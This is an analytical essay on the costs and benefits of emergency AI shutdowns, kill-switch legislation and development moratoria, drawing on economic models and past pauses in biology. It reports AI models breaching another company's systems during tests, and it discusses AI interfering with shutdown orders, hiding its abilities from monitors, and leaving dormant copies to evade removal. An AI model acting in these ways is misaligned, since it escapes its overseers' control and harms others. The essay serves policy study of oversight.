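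Officials should compare the harm a measure would do with the future damage they expect it to prevent, not with the damage already done. Suppose an incident has done 100 units of harm, the total is doubling every day, and it will reach 10,000 if nobody acts. A shutdown would stop the incident but do 1,000 units of harm itself. If officials act at once, the total harm is 1,100. If they wait until the incident has done 1,000, a little over three days later, the total is 2,000. Judging by past damage can also lead to needless action. If an incident has already done 5,000 units of harm but will do only another 200, a shutdown that does 1,000 units of harm would make matters worse.

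### Last-resort measures and exercises

In November 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined some of the most extreme options, including a global internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can destroy electronics over a wide area). He judged that either would cause vast collateral damage and might not work.

Under the break-even formula, a measure that would prevent a tenth of the loss is justified only if the loss is more than ten times the harm the measure does, even if officials are certain that the hazard is real. A measure that might fail and would certainly do enormous harm can therefore make sense only against a far worse hazard. Gruetzemacher similarly reserves the most severe measures for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future, and would require very reliable evidence and approval at the highest political level. A partial network shutdown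 would be easier to carry out than a global one, but might not stop an AI system from spreading elsewhere.

RAND has also rehearsed an AI emergency. In the four runs of its Robot Insurgency exercise, people acting as senior US officials had to respond to a major cyberattack. They struggled to work out who or what was behind it, which they needed to know to choose the right response. An official who mistook a foreign government's attack for a rogue AI's might shut down systems that defenders needed.

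Discussion exercises are good at exposing this kind of confusion. They are less useful for estimating how much harm the response would do, because no service is actually interrupted. A hospital could learn more by turning off its AI model for an afternoon, with extra staff on duty, and recording how much longer patients wait.

### OpenAI's 2026 incident and automatic shutdown

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had caused a cyber incident during tests of their hacking abilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The breach affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI datasets and had reported it a week earlier. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

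OpenAI has since worked on ways to shut its agents down automatically. The case for automatic shutdown is strongest during tests. The developer loses some research time when it stops an unreleased model, but the model has no customers who could be harmed by the shutdown, so even a slight suspicion justifies it.

False alarms matter more once customers depend on an agent. In an invented example, a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous tasks but also flags 0.1% of the safe ones. The monitor would stop 9 dangerous tasks and about 100 safe ones every day. That is probably worthwhile if each alarm stops only one task, since a customer can restart a safe task, but clearly not if each alarm switches off the whole service.

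Automatic systems are therefore best suited to small, reversible measures, and people should decide on large ones unless the harm would spread before anyone could respond. O'Brien and colleagues combine the two approaches in another of their invented incidents. An automatic limit suspends most access to a model in the middle of the night. When the fault continues, the staff on duty shut the model down completely without waking the chief executive, because the plan already gives them the authority.

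### Two proposed laws

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argued that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would require large developers to have that ability and let the government order them to use it.

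Earlier in the year, the MP Alex Sobel proposed *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment to a cyber security bill in the UK Parliament. Eleven other MPs from several parties backed it.

| | American bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A Secretary of State |
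| **Target** | An AI system that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if its operator earns at least $500 million a year from it | A data centre, or an AI system running in one |
| **Trigger** | An incident of a listed type has occurred | There are reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a computer network and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| **Report to the legislature** | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate |
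| **Conditions for restarting** | None | An incident report and steps to prevent a recurrence |
| **Expiry date** | None | None |

The American bill lists four types of incident. One is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Another is interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a third is an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism. The fourth is loss of control, which the bill defines much more broadly than Gruetzemacher does. It covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm.

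Because the definition is so broad, much depends on the bill's requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This wording compares the order with the hazard but does not mention the harm the order itself would do. The bill mentions backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only as matters for the department to consider when it writes rules about what companies must be able to do. A Secretary deciding whether to switch off a model that hospitals use would have no explicit duty to consider what would happen to the patients.

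Under the bill, the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. This would reduce the risk of acting on a false alarm, but it would also prevent the government from acting on a credible warning. PYMNTS reports that the sponsors cited the June order against Anthropic in support of the bill. However, the bill would probably not have authorised that order, because the jailbreak is not known to have led to any of the incidents the bill lists. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the breach of Hugging Face, which began during testing. The bill exempts testing, but breaching another company's systems arguably went beyond a test.

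A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Hospitals and other customers would have no right to ask for reconsideration, although they might know most about the harm. The company would have to notify them of the order as far as practicable, but not before it took effect.

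Companies would face fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order, and the bill provides no compensation if the order turns out to be needless. The fines should make companies comply, but they do nothing to make the Secretary more careful. An expiry date would help, because if an order lapsed after seven days, the Secretary would have to justify continuing it when more was known about the hazard and the harm caused by the order. The bill does make mistakes easier to correct by requiring the company to preserve the model's weights.

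The bill has also raised concerns about business continuity, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The bill had at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, but PolicyRisk lists no roll-call vote on it.

The British amendment sets a higher threshold because the risk must be catastrophic, which includes a reasonable likelihood of "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services". But closing a data centre could itself cause such disruption, since it may also run services unrelated to the faulty AI. The amendment does not require ministers to compare the harm from a closure with the risk from the AI. It requires regular exercises, but only to ensure that operators can receive and carry out an order, not to find out who would be harmed by a shutdown.

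The amendment's provisions for compensation are also narrow. If ministers believe an operator is breaking the rules and turn off its systems themselves, the operator can ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. The amendment sets out no such remedy against the original order, though the operator could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review.

### Whether one country can switch AI off

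Members of the House of Lords called for a similar power in September 2026 as a "vital safety net", according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea about a week later. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. Ministers argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a BBC report.

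The argument is good when the danger comes from people abroad. If foreign hackers are using a model to attack British companies, cutting off British users would prevent almost none of the harm and might deprive the companies' defenders of a tool they need. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from using the model in Britain. If a faulty model is overlooking urgent cases in British hospitals, switching it off there protects patients, whatever other countries do.

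The government may accept part of this. A week before the rejection, Howse reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That principle could support a shutdown power, but it doesn't establish when using one would do more good than harm.

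Critics of the proposal also pointed out that a kill switch does not reduce British companies' reliance on foreign technology (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). A foreign supplier or government can cut off a British hospital's AI model whether or not British ministers have a switch, so the hospital needs a fallback either way.

### Making a shutdown less harmful

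The hospital example shows how a fallback can change the decision. A full shutdown caused 20 serious harms and averted 60% of a possible 1,000, while a partial restriction caused 4 and averted 40%. Suppose hospitals now keep trained staff and a simple checklist ready as a fallback, so that the shutdown causes 8 serious harms and the restriction causes 2.

| | No fallback | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
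| Net harms averted by shutdown, if the probability of a fault is 5% | 10 | 22 |
| Net harms averted by restriction, at the same probability | 16 | 18 |
| Probability above which shutdown is better than restriction | 8% | 3% |

With the fallback, the supplier should shut the model down instead of only restricting it, and can do so on weaker evidence. The fallback reduces harm to patients during the shutdown and also lets the supplier choose a stronger measure.

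Gruetzemacher makes the same argument on a national scale. Food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and extra power capacity would reduce the harm of shutting down infrastructure, and leaders who expect manageable harm are more likely to act when they need to. Gruetzemacher limits this benefit to measures that somebody must authorise, because circuit breakers act automatically. That seems too narrow, because the engineers who design a circuit breaker can make it more sensitive if a needless cut-off does little damage.

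Such preparations would also help in a war or a severe storm. Gruetzemacher considers them more politically feasible than slowing AI development, but reports that no government has acted on existing research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Governments may readily agree with such preparations but struggle to pay for them.

### Objections to fallbacks and shutdown powers

Fallbacks are expensive to maintain. In the hospital example, when the supplier faces a 5% chance of a fault, a fallback raises the best available result from 16 net harms averted to 22. If such an alarm came once in ten years, the fallback would prevent an average of 0.6 harms a year. If each harm is counted as a death and valued at the UK transport department's figure of £1.22 million, the fallback would be worth about £730,000 a year for all the hospitals combined, which would not pay for many standby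 nurses. Ordinary outages strengthen the case for a fallback, because it would prevent 12 harms each time the model failed for as long as the planned shutdown lasts.

A fallback that nobody has tested can be worse than none. Suppose a hospital fallback works half the time. A shutdown causes 8 harms when it works and 40 when it fails, because the hospitals relied on it and made no other arrangements. The average is then 24 harms, compared with 20 if they had no fallback. Florida's nursing homes had similar trouble with their generators. Staff may also lose the skills they need to work without AI, so a fallback that passed its test two years ago might fail today.

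An earlier version of the same model is an easy fallback, but it may have the same fault. In one incident that O'Brien and colleagues imagine, the developer refuses to bring back its older models until it has checked them. O'Brien and colleagues also think that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

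Government officials could misuse shutdown powers to punish a company or silence a service that their critics use. The dispute over Anthropic shows how hard it can be to rule out a political motive. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal would make such abuse harder. Criminals or a hostile state might also try to send a false shutdown order. Secure communication channels, which the British amendment requires, would help prevent this.

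Making shutdowns less harmful might also tempt officials to order more of them. If a fallback cuts the harm of each shutdown from 20 to 8, there would have to be two and a half times as many needless shutdowns to do the same total harm as before. This could happen if officials fear blame only for missing a real emergency. That risk is a reason to review each order afterwards rather than to keep shutdowns dangerous.

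### What a plan should specify

A plan for a hospital's AI model should be very different from one for a consumer chatbot. In the table, the hospital model may be overlooking urgent cases, and the chatbot may be encouraging some users to harm themselves.

| | Hospital model | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Restrict the model if the probability of a fault exceeds 0.5%, and shut it down above 3% | Block the dangerous conversations as soon as staff confirm a pattern |
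| **Scope** | The affected task first, then the whole model | Conversations about self-harm first, then new users, then the whole service |
| **Notice** | An immediate call to each hospital, before the cut-off if possible | None before the block, but several weeks before a full closure if the block works |
| **Exemptions** | Wards with no working fallback, if a clinician checks every result | None for the dangerous conversations |
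| **Review date** | Every day | Every week |
| **Restart** | After outside testers approve it, a few hospitals at a time | After tests on similar conversations, for a small share of users at first |

The hospital thresholds come from the worked example with a fallback. A restriction that causes 2 harms and would avert 40% of 1,000 harms breaks even at a probability of 0.5%, and shutdown becomes the better choice at 3%. A real plan would need each hospital's own estimates and should set different thresholds for wards without a fallback.

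Exemptions are hardest to decide for the hospital. The emergency department may suffer most from losing the model, but its patients are also the most likely to die if the model misses something. Having a clinician check each result would reduce the danger and let the department keep using the model, but a busy department may not have the time. The decision is easier for the chatbot, because blocking conversations that encourage self-harm takes away little of value, provided that users in distress get help instead of an error message.

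Users also need notice for different reasons. A hospital needs a phone call that reaches someone who can bring in more staff, and even an hour's warning could help. People attached to a chatbot may need weeks to adjust.

The rule for restarting a model affects both the risk from the model and the harm caused by keeping it switched off. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. For the hospital model, each extra week of testing means another week of longer waits. If a few hospitals restart it first, their disruption ends sooner, and their staff can compare the model's decisions with their own before the other hospitals switch it back on.

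## Models and precedents for a moratorium on AI development

Unlike an emergency shutdown, a moratorium on AI development could last for years, and it would bind companies whose systems have harmed nobody. Users would mostly keep the tools they have, so the main loss would be the benefits of later systems. Both sides of the break-even rule are therefore counterfactual, so the argument relies heavily on models.

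### Proposals in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026, amid calls from industry and government for a pause (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes two measures. The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence, which covers any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second is a pause on advanced AI development, with no fixed end date, until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

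The ban's definition is broad. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors' own statements imply that AI already in use has traits the bill would outlaw. If so, the bill would also force companies to withdraw existing systems, and those withdrawals would cause harm. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would leave most uses of AI alone, but legislators would have to decide where ordinary programming with AI ends and self-improvement begins.

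Four nonprofits have turned to the courts instead. On 12 November they asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about their technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists AI self-improvement among five allegedly unlawful practices, and no court had ruled on it by 13 November. A ruling in the nonprofits' favour would bind only the five developers they sued.

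Other proposals depend on international agreement. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the United States to seek treaties against superintelligence. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban of unlimited duration on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Some company leaders would accept a milder version. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying he favours trying to slow down on similar terms.

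Companies that slow down together without a law may be sued. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models the choice as a trade of wealth against survival. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises people's consumption by a rate g each year but also carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Continuing for another year is worthwhile as long as

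δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is about 6.

If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so development should continue. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12% and development should stop immediately. The recommendation changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%, and Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures.

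How long development should continue at a 1% risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If γ is 1, v rises so slowly that they should run the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times as rich if they survived, but would have a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

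When γ is 2, the satisfaction a person gets from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is now 6 and cannot exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth, which is a poor reason to risk one's life.

Jones's second model includes the possibility that AI might also make people live longer. It treats the danger as a one-time risk when AI is adopted, and gives the maximum risk that would be worth taking if the alternative were never to adopt the technology.

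| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth to 10% a year | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a 10% risk and a γ of 2, people should refuse an AI that only makes them richer but accept one that also doubles their life expectancy, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Giving more weight to the future widens this gap. In a version where AI brings unlimited wealth immediately, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they halve.

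These cutoffs are a poor guide to a temporary moratorium, because a pause delays the benefits instead of giving them up. Jones's model favours going ahead at the same 10% risk with a γ of 2 and halved death rates. Even then, on his assumptions, waiting a year would be better than adopting AI immediately if the year's safety work cut the risk to about 9.5%. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety progress to the model. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was best in some cases.

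### The best time to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about extinction risk, asks when a launch would be best for people who are alive today. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately, rather than never, increases life expectancy if

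(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. That startling figure depends on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows people to delay the launch while researchers make the technology safer. In this version, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. Another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than the share of people who would die during that year but would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%.

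Caring less about the distant future can reverse the result. If the risk is 50% and waiting would not reduce it, launching gives an average of 700 years, compared with 40 without launching. But if people value each year 3% less than the year before, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. A 50% chance of 33 years is worth less than 18, so the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching. Launching at once becomes the best choice again if life after the launch would be twice as good.

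Bostrom also overstates the harm of a short delay by assuming too high a death rate. He writes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, 0.75% of the world's population. In his model the figure is 2.5% from the first year, because he spreads deaths evenly over time. But most people alive now are young and will die decades from now. With realistic death rates, the best delay from a starting risk of 20% would be several years instead of eight months.

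The timing of the pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers could then test the system itself. On that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years. This gives little support to an early, open-ended moratorium, but it does support having the power to impose a pause later. However, Bostrom is guessing that safety research would speed up at that stage, and a company or country leading a race may be unwilling to stop then.

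Critics object mostly to what Bostrom leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom points out that the model ignores future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a small risk of extinction, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter argued that counting only the welfare of existing people determines the answer in advance. Others asked why longer life had to come from superintelligence rather than ordinary medical research, and noted that a failed launch could leave people in servitude, which might be worse than death.

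Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this moral view as the whole truth, and that exploring one view at a time is normal in philosophy. He added that governments already spend much more on living people than on distant generations. That is true, but a government can favour its present citizens without being indifferent to whether anyone comes after them. Haggstrom's demand for consent has its own difficulty, because a long ban would also impose a choice on dying people who might want to take the risk.

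### What a pause could cost

The greatest harm from a moratorium could be delayed medicine. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The actual number of deaths from delay would be much lower at first, because new treatments need trials and take years to reach most patients. Bostrom acknowledges this about the medical benefits of less advanced AI.

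Lost growth is less serious in these models unless γ is close to 1. Jones's later work suggests that societies should be willing to pay a lot for safety. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he places no value on future generations. This could support a moratorium, but it could equally support paying for safety research while development continues.

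Opponents also fear that the pause would not hold. Bostrom lists ways it could backfire. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or to military programmes with less public oversight. Governments might cheat on a treaty or build an intrusive system to enforce it. If e, the averted share of the loss in the break-even rule, depends on everyone stopping, a pause in one country may avert very little. It could increase the danger if it put a reckless developer in the lead. Supporters can answer that this is why they want a treaty, and that Hassabis and Amodei made their support conditional on others joining, though a conditional offer is easy to make while nobody else has agreed.

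The most disputed drawback of a moratorium is its effect on safety research. Some company leaders support a slowdown so that safety measures can catch up, and in Bostrom's model extra time can be very valuable when the risk is high and research is steadily reducing it. Opponents reply that researchers learn most from the newest systems, so a ban on building them would also slow safety work. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, and AI might then advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Both sides could be right about different kinds of pause, because researchers would still have new models to study under a halt on releases but not under a halt on training. In Bostrom's model, the case for waiting is weakest when safety work makes almost no progress, so supporters of a pause need to explain what researchers would do with the time.

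A pause that comes too early may also make people less willing to accept a later one. Evidence from tornado warnings suggests that the size of this false-alarm effect is hard to predict.

### Two pauses in biology

Scientists have twice halted a promising line of biological research because of what it might release.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Experiments that gave bacteria new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes, or DNA from animal viruses | New US government funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals |
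| **Who had to stop** | Scientists everywhere, voluntarily | Federally funded researchers; officials asked others to stop voluntarily |
| **Length** | July 1974 to February 1975 | October 2014 to December 2017 |
| **How it ended** | A conference agreed on safety rules | The government adopted a review process for risky proposals |

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined together from different organisms. Paul Berg, an American biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter calling for the first pause in research using it. About 140 people then met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for more dangerous ones, but to keep putting off the most hazardous work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the rules into formal guidelines in June 1976.

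Nobody appears to have measured how much harm this pause did. It was probably small, since few laboratories could do the work and bacteria were already making human insulin by 1978. The epidemics people had feared never came, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. In hindsight the alarm was largely false, but researchers lost only seven months while working out how to proceed.

The gain-of-function pause followed accidents at American government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. It initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. Half of those concerned MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease for which researchers needed infected mice to test vaccines and drugs. The exemptions show that a pause aimed at dangerous work had also stopped work on defences. Nobody knows what discoveries the remaining delays prevented, or whether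 the pause prevented an accident. The review process that replaced the pause did not end the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

Past pauses suggest how long an AI pause might last if it depends on new rules. Formal American guidelines came 23 months after Berg's letter, and the gain-of-function review took 38 months. Sanders and Casar's regulator might take longer, because Congress would have to create it first. Pauses can also last longer than planned. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments on making bird flu more contagious, and it lasted a year. None of these pauses became permanent, though, which is weak evidence against the fear that a temporary moratorium on AI would never end.

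Neither case shows whether an AI moratorium would do more good than harm. Researchers could test some fears about recombinant DNA in sealed laboratories, where they found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were much less infectious than the virus itself. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a future AI system would escape human control. Compliance was also easier in biology because Berg's colleagues were a small group with little money at stake, and the American government could enforce the second pause by withholding grants. AI developers pay for their own research, compete across borders and expect large profits from the systems a moratorium would stop.

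## Where the lesson from disasters fails for catastrophic AI risk

Evacuations, culls and reactor closures have sometimes done more harm than the hazard would have. Someone could accept that evidence and still deny that it is a reason to hold back in an AI emergency that might kill billions of people. Most of the differences between a catastrophic risk and the hazards in those cases favour acting sooner.

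### Why the record may not carry over

In the earlier emergencies, the possible harm had a rough upper limit. Fallout from one plant could endanger only a certain number of towns, and a plane crash caused by volcanic ash could kill a few hundred people. Scientists understood how radiation injures people and how ash stops an engine, even if they didn't know the doses. Officials could also correct their mistakes. On the sixth day of the airspace closure, European regulators dropped the rule against flying through any ash.

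People usually learn from a disaster and prepare for the next one, but a catastrophic AI failure might leave no chance to do so. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) calls a loss that nobody can recover from "ruin", like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can't keep playing. Because ruin can't happen repeatedly, nobody can have a record of how often it happens.

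Unlike a hurricane, an AI system might also act against the response. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, deceive the people trying to remove it, and start up again once they relax. A quiet week after a shutdown would be little evidence that the danger had passed if the system had an interest in appearing harmless.

Some decisions become irreversible well before any catastrophe. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that a government may have no remedy once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download. They think Mythos was a fairly easy case, because companies with early access could fix their software within weeks. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and other defences against a biological weapon designed with AI would take much longer to prepare.

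### What the break-even rule implies

Suppose a measure costs 10,000 lives and would halve a risk to all 8 billion people. The break-even rule gives

break-even probability = 10,000 / (0.5 × 8,000,000,000) = 1 in 400,000

In the hospital example, a full shutdown broke even at a probability of about 1 in 30. The threshold here is much lower because the possible loss is so large, and counting future generations would lower it further. The threshold is higher if the measure is less effective or does more harm.

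| People at risk | Share of the loss averted | Lives the measure costs | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 50% | 10,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 8 billion | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 8 billion | 50% | 1 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 80 million | 50% | 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

Ordinary testing can't show that a risk is below 1 in 400,000. If a system passes all n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 / n. Getting that limit down to 1 in 400,000 would take 1.2 million tests, all resembling the real emergency.

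Waiting for better information can also be a mistake, although it was the best plan in the hospital model when delay did no harm. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and the measure would avert 50% of the loss if taken now. A week's investigation would settle whether the danger is real, but the measure could then avert only 25%. Acting now saves 390,000 lives on average, after subtracting the 10,000 lives lost to the measure itself, while waiting saves about 200,000. Even if the investigation gives perfect information, waiting saves more lives on average only when the probability is below about 1 in 200,000.

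### Fat tails

These calculations treat the loss as a single number. Officials usually face a range of possible losses, and the average may depend mainly on the worst of them. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) examines what happens when the range has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme.

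Suppose an accident will kill at least 1,000 people, has a 1 in 10 chance of killing more than 10,000, a 1 in 100 chance of killing more than 100,000, and so on up to the whole population of the world. Each tenfold range of death tolls then adds about 2,300 deaths to the expected total. The chance of more than a million deaths is only 1 in 1,000, but an analyst who ignored it for that reason would leave out more than half of the expected deaths. With a thin tail, the probabilities would fall so fast that ignoring the extremes would make almost no difference.

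Weitzman argues that fat tails arise naturally when people don't understand a system well, because they can't learn much from experience about events far outside it. He combined 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and allowed for the gases that thawing soils would release. He roughly estimated that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he called "wildly uncertain". In his mathematical model, the expected value of setting aside a little more for the future becomes infinite unless the analyst limits how much it is worth paying to avoid the end of civilization. The policy advice then depends heavily on that limit.

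This result, known as the dismal theorem, is disputed. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concludes that it holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft by Rendall (2017), reports that Nordhaus also thought a climate catastrophe would require governments to remain improbably complacent as warning signs appeared. This is a good reply for a danger that develops over two centuries, but a weaker one for an AI system that might fail within days or hide the warning signs. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

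Even without the theorem, when experts disagree about a severe danger, the best policy may follow the expert who is less likely to be right. Rendall adapts Weitzman's example of a homeowner with two advisers on fire insurance. One puts the yearly chance of the house burning down at 1 in 10,000, and the other at 1 in 1,000. The owner would lose $500,000 in a fire, insurance costs $200 a year, and the owner is 60% confident in the first adviser. Weighting the two estimates by the owner's confidence gives an expected loss of $230 a year, so the owner should buy the insurance, even though the more trusted adviser's estimate implies a loss of only $50.

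### Special principles for catastrophes

Several writers have proposed that catastrophic risks need their own rule. In its strong form, the general precautionary principle requires regulating an activity even without proof that it is likely to do significant harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because regulating and not regulating both create risks, so it forbids every option. But in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends precautions against worst cases that would be catastrophic. He argues that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss, and that politicians may delay because the costs of precautions come immediately and the benefits much later. He also relies on the distinction between risks with known probabilities and uncertainties without them.

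Taleb and colleagues go further. They argue that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin, however small, because small risks accumulate:

probability of ruin after n exposures = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the probability of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and keeps rising towards certainty. This is a good argument against repeatedly releasing systems that each carry the same small risk. It doesn't apply to a risk that people take only once. It also fails if people learn to reduce the risk fast enough, since a risk that starts at 1% and halves with every release never adds up to more than 2%.

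Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because an accident does local damage. They also say that overreacting to a local risk typically does more harm than good, like dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth. This is consistent with the finding that people overreacted at Fukushima. But they put genetically modified crops in the same class as threats to human survival, which shows that the rule's scope depends heavily on who decides which risks are systemic.

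A more cautious proposal, by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, limits the use of "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four conditions for using it:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
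- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

A day's pause in testing an unreleased model could easily meet the second condition, but a long moratorium might not, because it could delay treatments for people who are already dying.

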